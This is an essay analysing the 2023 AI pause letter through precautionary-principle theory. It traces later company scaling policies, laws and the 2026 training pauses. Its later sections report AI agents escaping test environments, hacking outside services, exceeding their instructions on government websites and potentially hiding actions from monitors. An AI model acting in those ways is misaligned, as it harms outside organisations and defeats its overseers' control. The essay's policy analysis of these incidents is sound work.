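| Duration | "At least 6 months" | Low if the pause ends on time, high if it doesn't |

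The threat is less clearly defined than the phrase "profound risks" suggests, because the Future of Life Institute did not distinguish the risk of propaganda from the risk of losing control of civilisation. Societies have lived with propaganda for centuries, and few people would stop a whole line of research over it.

The low bar for knowledge exposes the letter to a common complaint about precaution, that it makes people give too much attention to very unlikely disasters. Sandin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary food colouring that has a one in 10¹⁹ chance of giving someone cancer over a lifetime. A rule against anything that might cause cancer would absurdly forbid it. They reply that a sensible rule applies only when there is some evidence of danger. The rule can define the required evidence in words, as a Swedish chemicals law of 1985 did with the phrase "reasonable scientific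 foundation", or it can exclude risks below a set probability.

The institute did neither. This mattered little in March 2023, when many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent or more, far above the risk from the food colouring. It would matter more if the rule stayed in force, because nobody could say when the danger had become small enough to ignore.

### Strong, weak or both

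The case for calling the letter strong precaution is that it made stopping the default for systems more powerful than GPT-4 and required developers to prove safety to the standard used in criminal courts. This closely resembles Stewart's prohibition. The letter was even stricter for the first six months, because a developer could not have earned an exemption by proving its system safe.

Someone who thinks the letter weak can correctly point out that the pause was short, affected only a few companies and left existing products on sale. The institute also called it "merely a stepping back" and wanted risks to be manageable rather than absent. These facts show that the pause was mild, but a mild measure can still follow a strict rule. For example, if a town closes a footbridge until an engineer certifies that it is safe, the rule is strict even though the closure inconveniences very few people.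 Under the Rio principle, the town could have left the bridge open, but it couldn't have used the engineers' uncertainty as a reason to postpone affordable repairs.

The letter is best described as a strong rule with a narrow scope. That description depends mainly on the words "at least" in its call for a pause of at least six months. The better reading of the letter as a whole is that six months was a minimum and the protocols had to be ready before training resumed, which placed a real burden of proof on the laboratories. If they could have resumed in late September whatever happened, they would have lost nothing by failing to prove their systems safe, and the letter would have asked for a short suspension rather than strong precaution.

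The words "only once we are confident" also support the strong reading, since they apply to powerful AI systems in general and set no end date. The clauses about existing products and "stepping back" only limit what the rule covers. Even that limit would not have lasted, since developers soon built models more powerful than GPT-4.

### Pausing has risks too

The best-known objection to strong precaution comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* presents this objection as half of a dilemma. Critics say that weak precaution is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking care. They say that strong precaution is incoherent, because regulations can also do harm, so a rule against possible harm forbids the regulations it recommends.

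Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics website, applies the objection to AI. Slowing AI down could prevent harm, but it could also delay vaccines and other medical advances. There was also a risk that careful companies would pause while reckless ones continued in secret. Developers could also have kept buying chips and then trained a much larger model as soon as the pause ended, making the next step bigger and harder to predict.

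If every activity that might do serious harm had to stop until its proponent proved it safe beyond a reasonable doubt, the institute would have had to prove the pause safe too, which it could not have done.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to apply the rule only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Most losses from a six-month delay would then not count, even though some, such as deaths that a better medicine would have prevented, are irreversible for the people concerned. But Steel explains that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution could itself cause harm that is bad enough and plausible enough to trigger the rule. A long American pause might let a hostile government build the most powerful AI first, which some people would consider a catastrophe. That is much less plausible over six months, so restricting the rule to catastrophes avoids the contradiction far better for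 a short pause than for an indefinite one.

Another reply is that people have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to do good. Steel objects that a government acts when it imposes a regulation, so it has to answer for the harm the regulation does. Under the letter's proposals, a laboratory that chooses not to train a model is refraining from a risky act and can fairly say that avoiding harm comes first, but a government that orders the laboratory to stop can't use this defence so easily.

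Consent is a better reason for treating the two risks differently. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss the view that a possible harm becomes unacceptable when it is imposed on people who have not agreed to it. Someone may play Russian roulette alone, but may not point the gun at another person, however small the chance that it fires. This view fits the institute's complaint about "unelected tech leaders". Patients waiting for a new drug have not consented to a pause either, but an elected government at least has some authority to decide for them.

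Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk. His test first requires consistency, meaning that the standard of harm and evidence that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. It then requires efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass. A six-month pause does reasonably well on consistency because it was probably less likely to cause a catastrophe than unrestrained training was, though neither side could measure these probabilities.

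The proposal does worse on efficiency, because the institute did not show that milder measures would fail. Developers could have trained larger models under tighter security, stopping at intervals to test them, or, as OpenAI had suggested, limited the growth of computing power. These measures might have been inadequate, and a company racing its competitors might have ignored them, but someone who proposes a halt should explain why they aren't enough.

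*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives some support to stronger measures. It argues that weighing costs and benefits can itself favour precaution when AI is closely connected to other systems, because one failure may cause others. For example, if many banks relied on the same model, a single fault could affect them all at once. This is a better argument for care in releasing models than for a halt to training, since banks do not depend on a model that is still being trained.

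Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that forbids all possible harm, but few defenders of precaution want such a rule. According to Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, Sunstein himself had accepted some role for the precautionary principle by 2021. Applied to the letter, his objection is mainly that the risks of pausing must be compared with the risks of continuing. The institute had a partial answer to this for a six-month pause, but very little of one for a longer pause.

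### Avoiding the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a version of precaution based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between an option that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would give up the chance of 15 to avoid a 5. Gardiner therefore applies the rule only under four conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls.

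The first condition, that nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, was largely met in March 2023. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranged from almost zero to more than a third, and there were no past cases to test them against.

Next, the people deciding must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. This is plausible for a six-month pause, since most people could have made do with GPT-4 until the autumn. It is much less plausible for a twenty-year pause, particularly for someone with a disease that better AI might help to cure.

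The outcomes of the rejected option must also be unacceptable, and losing control of civilisation certainly would be. But the cautious option has to guarantee something better. As Steel summarises it, Gardiner's rule explicitly requires the precaution to ensure that people avoid the catastrophe. A six-month pause does not ensure this, because the laboratories could train the same dangerous system afterwards.

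Finally, the threat must be realistic. LeCun thought it wasn't, at least for systems anyone knew how to build, while many signatories thought it was. If "realistic" only means that credible scientists have arguments for it, the threat meets this condition.

The weakness is the lack of a guarantee. To see how much this matters, suppose that a six-month delay does 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe does 99, and there are three possibilities for the next system.

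| Choice | The system is safe | It is dangerous, and a pause would reveal this | It is dangerous, and a pause would reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for six months | −1 | −1 | −100 |
| Continue | 0 | −99 | −99 |

The worst outcome of pausing is −100 and the worst outcome of continuing is −99, so maximin recommends continuing. This is a silly reason to continue, and a small change in the values would reverse it. If the catastrophe were human extinction, six more months of life for everyone would surely be worth more than 1 unit, and maximin would recommend pausing. In either case, the recommendation depends on a small difference between two disasters and leaves out the possibility that the pause saves everyone.

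A rival rule called minimax regret does better. It compares each result with the best result available in the same circumstances. By that measure, pausing could lose at most 1 unit and continuing could lose 98, so pausing is the better choice. The rule also counts forgone benefits, which suits a technology that might be very useful.

Maximin fits the letter only if the pause lasts until developers have shown that the system is safe. The worst outcome is then that people give up advanced AI for good, which is bad but presumably better than a catastrophe. But people might well care about the gains they would forgo, which puts Gardiner's second condition in doubt. The short pause fails a different one of his conditions.

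Steel objects more generally that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. If people would give up almost nothing by taking a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every rule recommends taking it. They need a rule for cases in which the precaution requires a significant sacrifice and may not work, as with the pause the letter proposed.

### Two ways of being wrong

Since 2013 an industry group in Brussels has promoted an "innovation principle", under which European institutions should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Some advocates go further and want governments to permit new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible, because both require regulators to account for the losses from stopping something harmless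 as well as from allowing something harmful.

The argument uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable evidence. Suppose regulators test each planned AI system and get a danger score. Harmless systems average 0 and harmful ones average d, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A large d means that the test separates them well. The regulators stop any system that scores above a cutoff, x. Let h be the probability that a system is harmful, C the cost of a mistaken stop and B the harm that a correct stop avoids. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is:

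x = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − h)C / hB]

If B is very large compared with C, the cutoff falls so low that regulators stop almost everything. Kaivanto identifies this extreme with weak precaution, because regulators act without waiting for better science. At the opposite extreme, they allow almost everything, which is the weak innovation principle. In between, they wait and monitor the evidence. In the table, C is 1 and B is 99.

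| Chance that a system is harmful | Poor test (d = 0.5): harmless systems stopped | Poor test: harmful systems stopped | Good test (d = 3): harmless systems stopped | Good test: harmful systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost all | Almost all | 24% | 99% |
| 1% | 40% | 60% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.1% | Almost none | Almost none | 1% | 77% |

Regulators who disagree about the probability of harm still make fairly similar decisions if they have a good test for harmful systems. With a poor test, they may disagree about nearly every system, because a regulator who thinks 10 per cent of new systems are harmful should stop practically all of them, while one who thinks 0.1 per cent are harmful should let practically all of them through. Kaivanto expects this polarisation when people stop trusting science to tell harmful technology from harmless. It may help explain why the two sides in the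 debate over the letter looked at GPT-4 and reached opposite conclusions.

The letter's proposed pause would have stopped every training run above GPT-4 without examining any of them, so it belongs at the extreme where regulators stop everything. No one in March 2023 could reliably test whether an untrained model would be dangerous, so d was close to zero. Under those conditions, ordinary weighing of harms and benefits can justify a temporary stop if the expected harm it avoids is greater than the expected loss from stopping by mistake.

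This condition matters because if six months of research had only a one in ten chance of revealing a fault, B would fall from 99 to about 10. Regulators with the poor test and a 10 per cent estimate of harm would then no longer have a case for stopping every system. They would stop only about 48 per cent of the harmless ones and 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

Kaivanto's analysis also shows that a high standard of proof isn't always a sign of strong precaution. People may demand 99 per cent confidence because they have weighed a large possible loss against a small delay. In stronger forms of precaution, they refuse to trade safety against anything else, so the standard stays the same however long the delay lasts. The letter contains some of each. Its call for confidence to rise with a system's potential effects leaves room for weighing, but "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is a fixed standard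 that developers would have to meet even if waiting meant losing a great deal.

The letter lacks the last step of Kaivanto's method, which is to compare the costs and benefits of each possible intervention and choose the best. This step would have been hard for anyone because, as Kaivanto concedes, general-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can list all the costs of a mistake. The method is useful for showing what people disagreed about, but it doesn't provide the estimates of costs and benefits that the last step requires.

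### Does deep uncertainty favour going ahead?

In the same week that the letter became public, the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about what to do when nobody can predict a technology's effects. Cowen started the debate on 27 March with a post called *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), and Alexander replied. Neither discussed the letter in these posts, but Zvi reported that Cowen strongly opposed a pause and was promoting its other critics.

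In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the Free Press reprint of his essay, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw what printing would do. Printing helped bring about modern science, but also religious wars and, much later, the books of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen would still choose to have it. He thinks AI's long-term effects are just as hard to foresee, that every specific scenario is unlikely, and that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to predictions of human extinction. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

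Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, so he thought survival was more likely than not, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty.

Alexander tried three ways of rescuing Cowen's argument, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first was that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. He objected that people could equally compare AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has tended to end badly for the less intelligent one, and that Cowen had not explained why his comparison was better. The second was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1 per cent.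 He objected that this assumes the outcomes are equally likely, and that anyone could lower the figure by adding harmless reasons for the aliens' visit to the list. The third was that we should treat any danger that nobody has proved as having zero probability. He compared this to doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, when nobody had yet studied the question.

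Alexander was right about all three, but his own default has a similar problem. He wrote that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or be a disappointment, and these can't all have a 50 per cent chance. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* drew a better lesson, that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

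Cowen also made a better argument, which Alexander did not address. To someone asking whether we would board a plane without knowing if it could land, Cowen answered that staying on the ground was not an option. He argued that American dominance and technological calm were ending anyway, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without advanced AI. They might as well get some benefit from it, and AI might help with other threats. Cowen also feared that waiting would let China take the lead, and he saw no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

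This is a historical version of Sunstein's objection, and it shows that a pause could not have kept the world as it was. But a world that is already risky can become riskier, so there is still reason to take precautions. Cowen's argument is also much stronger against giving up AI than against a six-month delay, during which people could have kept every benefit of GPT-4.

The exchange supports weak precaution. If Alexander is right, uncertainty is no reason for confidence, and critics are too quick to call this point trivial when intelligent people still dispute it. But his argument does not show that uncertainty is a reason to stop. To show that, advocates of a pause needed to estimate the danger and explain why stopping would reduce it. Cowen pressed them on this in May, arguing on EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people who expect AI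 to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk, a drawback the letter does not consider.

### What the signatories expected

Struckman and Kupiec did their interviews for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every other early signatory connected with MIT, in the hope of getting more replies. They asked for a half-hour conversation and offered two short online forms to people who didn't have time. About a quarter of the people they contacted took part. The interviewees lived on five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and company heads. All of them read and approved how the paper represented them.

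The researchers acknowledge their "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They interviewed only early signatories, many of whom the Future of Life Institute had personally approached. MIT staff were overrepresented, and nobody knows how the other three quarters would have answered. The interviews took place some weeks after the letter came out, when it was clear that no laboratory would stop, so some people may have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been.

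Subject to those limits, the answers were consistent. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, was typical in not "expecting or hoping that there will be a six-month pause". The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Most interviewees did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears, but everyone agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and some wanted the pause. One of them, the software developer Simon Mendelsohn, thought slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare.

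Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, gave a reason for signing that sounds like strong precaution. Engineers normally release a product, see what goes wrong and correct it, but he thought that with AI there might be only one chance to get something right. He also said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that he signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

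These interviews could suggest that the letter was weaker than it looks, since many of its supporters only wanted to send a warning. But supporters who expected the request to fail may still have wanted it to succeed, just as people often vote sincerely for candidates who have no chance. Baeza-Yates's answer is stronger evidence, because he disagreed with the request itself.

It is also unclear whose intentions should count. The institute's leaders later said they wanted training to stop until developers could demonstrate safety, which is a stronger demand than the letter makes. Many signatories wanted something milder. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. If intentions determined how strong the precaution was, the same letter would be strong precaution for Aguirre and a general appeal for care for Rosman.

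The letter's strength as a rule therefore depends on its wording. If a government had adopted it, officials would have had to apply the clauses about GPT-4, six months and reasonable doubt, and OpenAI's lawyers would have argued over those clauses rather than over what Perilli had hoped for. The signatories' intentions matter for judging how many of them supported the rule itself.

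## After the six months: what companies and governments required instead of a pause

By 22 September 2023, six months after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter, the leading laboratories had not agreed on a pause and no government had imposed a moratorium on training.

OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked, apparently for its own reasons. Sam Altman said at an MIT event on 13 April 2023 that an early draft of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, and he complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May he told a Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. In November he told the Financial Times that the company was working on it.

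Altman's remarks did not amount to the pause the letter called for. OpenAI had made no commitment, outsiders could not check what it was training, and a company may put off a large training run only because it is waiting for chips.

On 10 May Google announced that it was already training Gemini, whose largest version took more than twice GPT-4's computation, by Epoch AI's estimate. The letter would have required Google to stop while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, its main rival, which had no such training to interrupt, according to Altman. Google therefore had little reason to accept the pause.

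Elon Musk drew much criticism for inconsistency because he signed the letter and then launched an AI company, xAI, on 12 July. He had incorporated it in Nevada on 9 March, almost two weeks before the date on the letter. But xAI did not obviously break the letter's terms. The letter asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, Grok-1, scored below GPT-4 in the test results xAI published in November. A pause would have helped a newcomer catch up, which is some reason to be suspicious of Musk's signature, though it doesn't prove his motive.

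On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The order was based on privacy law and did not restrict training. In April the authority published a list of changes it wanted, including clearer privacy notices and age checks, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI knew what it had to do to get the order lifted and who would decide whether it had done it, which laboratories could not have learned from the pause letter.

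The United States chose voluntary commitments. In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would test new models before releasing them, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any already released, and they named GPT-4 among the released models. The letter had used almost the same threshold, but to trigger a pause rather than testing. Eight more companies joined in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. One was Stability AI, whose head had signed the pause letter.

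The institute's verdict was mixed. In a September press release, it acknowledged that the six months had passed and called for regulation. Max Tegmark told the Guardian that the letter had achieved more than he expected, citing the Senate hearings and Britain's upcoming AI safety summit. He also said that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt unable to stop alone. That fits the institute's guess in March, but it is Tegmark's account of private conversations, and company leaders had nothing to lose by telling a campaigner that they would stop if others did.

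### Promises to stop under stated conditions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six months ended. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

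Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computation used to train a model grew fourfold, including during training. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more operations. The policy's condition for ending a pause was much clearer than the letter's, because training could continue once the safeguards for the next level were in place. However, Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for the highest levels.

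The policy came to put the burden of proof partly on Anthropic. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the next level of safeguards, so it applied them. Uncertainty counted against the model, as it does in strong precaution, but Anthropic released the model with tighter security rather than halting.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Far more of the key actors joined this promise to stop than any other. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise it for setting them too high.

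OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework names several kinds of dangerous ability and commits OpenAI to halting development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until suitable safeguards are in place. A 2025 revision added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe".

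Anthropic kept a weaker promise in an appendix. When it has a lead over its competitors, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has the lead.

| Promise | What sets off a stop | What ends it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A model's abilities get ahead of the safeguards | The required safeguards are in place | Anthropic |
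| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A company cannot keep risks below its threshold | The company brings the risks below it | Each company |
| OpenAI's framework | A model reaches a "Critical" level of ability | Suitable safeguards are in place | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic risk, while Anthropic is ahead | A strong argument that it has contained the risk, or the loss of its lead | Anthropic |

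Anthropic's argument for the change rests on the problem the two laboratories face in the game described earlier, where pausing alone gives the worst result. It may well be right that a lone pause by a careful company makes things worse. But the new exit condition allows training to resume once a rival has caught up, even if nothing has become safer. The closer the race, the shorter the delay the policy can require, even though companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

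The 2023 promise was also more useful to competitors. A rival that believed Anthropic would stop at a known danger point had some reason to stop there too, whereas a promise that lapses as soon as the rival catches up encourages it to catch up.

### Reporting, assessing and proving

Laws can impose three different duties on a developer. A duty to report requires it to tell the government about a training run or an accident. A duty to assess requires it to look for dangers and usually to do something about them. Only a duty to prove safety before training changes the default from going ahead to waiting, because the developer may not start until it has produced enough evidence.

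President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, mainly required companies to report information. Those planning to train models above its compute threshold had to tell the federal government about the training, how they were protecting the model from theft and the results of safety tests. They did not need anyone's permission, so a company could in principle have reported an alarming result and carried on.

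California's SB 1047 came much closer to the letter. Before training a model above a set size and cost, a developer would have had to write a detailed safety plan, secure the model against theft and build in the ability to shut it down completely. The plan would have had to explain how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid making a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such harm, and the bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

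An earlier draft of the bill had demanded "reasonable assurance" of safety, the phrase that American law uses for the riskiest medical devices. In August 2024, legislators changed this to "reasonable care", a considerably weaker standard because a developer can take reasonable care and still be unsure whether the model is safe. The bill also did not require an official to approve the plan before training started. California's attorney general could have sued the developer, but would have had to prove the case.

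Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. His first objection concerns the main weakness of a compute trigger. Musk supported the bill, and OpenAI opposed it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, publish the results of risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain why, as Pho reported, the law did not cover the hacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

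SB 53 gives company promises some legal force. If a developer's framework includes a promise to halt training under certain conditions, California can fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking it. But the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does much more to discourage a company from quietly ignoring a promise than to stop it from openly withdrawing one.

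The European Union's AI Act goes further on assessment. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which can be before training ends. A developer that wants an exemption must argue that its model poses no systemic risk, so it carries the burden of proof on that question. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but it must justify the order.

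The closest European counterpart to the letter is a commitment in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, both during training and before release. They make this determination themselves, although the European Commission can ask to see their reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

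| Law | Report | Assess | Prove safety before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Yes | Share test results | No |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | No, but a safety plan had to come first |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, by the developer's own methods | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these laws treats a training run as American law treats a new drug. SB 1047, which never took effect, would have moved some of the work to before training. In August 2026, after the first hacks, members of Congress were still working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

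### OpenAI stops twice

The companies' own promises therefore mattered most when, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped its research systems from running leading models in ways that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed each task to decide whether it could safely restart.

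OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until smaller experiments had given it "more evidence of alignment". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that other research and product work continued and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

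The hack was only part of the reason. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra had not taken part in the hack. OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had better safeguards. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof of danger.

This episode is decent evidence that a written condition can work. OpenAI had named the dangerous ability in advance, tested for it and acted on an uncertain result, at what it called great cost. But OpenAI also ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided when they were good enough. By 8 September it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first model OpenAI rated a Critical cybersecurity risk. An outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI did several months of safety work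 in a few weeks or settled for less.

Anthropic also paused work on unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had dropped its firm promise to pause only five months earlier, so a company can still pause without such a promise.

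In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its systems failed again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) links it instead to the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Reuters' account fits the dates better. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it would have started around 20 September, several days before the disclosure. The disclosure may explain why the public heard about the pause when it did.

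OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Delaying a release protects customers, but it would not have prevented either of the escapes, which happened inside OpenAI's own research systems.

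### "Only when we are confident"

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The letter had asked that people develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks. The wording is very similar, but OpenAI's condition is much easier to meet.

The letter requires confidence about what a system will do, whereas OpenAI required confidence that it had added safeguards. A company can be sure it has added safeguards without being sure they are enough. OpenAI presumably meant safeguards that work, but it published no test for this.

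The institute never said who "we" were. In OpenAI's statement the word means OpenAI, but a company can be "confident" because its managers are, even if the people who built the model disagree. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed by November that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

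The order of events also differed. The institute wanted confidence before anyone trained the next system, in case the first serious failure was irreversible. OpenAI stopped after its models had broken into other organisations' computers. The damage was limited, so the company could learn from it, as societies did with asbestos and poisonous medicines, but nobody had guaranteed beforehand that the failure would be survivable.

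OpenAI seems to have used the September halt well. Reuters reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI also barred the training systems from the internet.

The earlier formula shows why such a short stop is easy to justify. If a six-month delay does 1 unit of harm, an 11-day delay does about 0.06. Suppose a harmful system would do 99 units and the halt has a one in ten chance of exposing or repairing a fault. OpenAI should then stop unless it is more than 99.4 per cent confident that the system is safe. For a six-month pause with the same chance of success, the threshold is about 91 per cent. Even if the 11-day halt has only a one in a hundred chance of success, OpenAI should stop unless it is more than about 94 per cent confident. Short halts suit security flaws, which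 engineers can find and repair in days, but working out whether a model has dangerous goals may take far longer.

Outsiders had confirmed little of this when OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed. In a review earlier in the year, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

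One of OpenAI's new rules is closer to strong precaution than the halts are. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule has a clear trigger, default, burden of proof and exit condition. It is practical because each pause affects one task and may last only an hour or two. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

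### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

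This stop resembles what the institute asked for more than any other in 2026. It applies before training, to a model more powerful than those already in use, and does not depend on any evidence about that model. It also combines a minimum period ("at least six weeks") with a condition for resuming, which is the most sensible reading of the letter's "at least 6 months".

Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wants to use the delay to improve the security of its models and the quality of their alignment, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to this work from the teams that make its models more capable. But "satisfied" is no more precise than "confident", and Anthropic again decides for itself whether the condition is met. The earliest date for resuming is in January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the condition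 will delay anything beyond the six weeks.

Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If that is right, a company that paused alone for the letter's six months would probably lose its lead over its American rivals and might lose much of its lead over China. This makes a six-month pause by one company very unlikely, and it is a reason to want all the key actors to pause together.

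Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition puts the burden of proof on those who think safe AI is impossible, whereas the letter put it on developers to show that they could build AI safely.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that delay costs little, because a single day's price has many causes and the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. It does count slightly against the idea that shareholders will never tolerate a delay.

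### The White House accord

The letter called on governments to step in if the laboratories did not pause quickly. By September 2026 the American government had more evidence of danger than anyone had in 2023, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. President Trump refused. Condon quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and he meant to keep that lead. That week, however, he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

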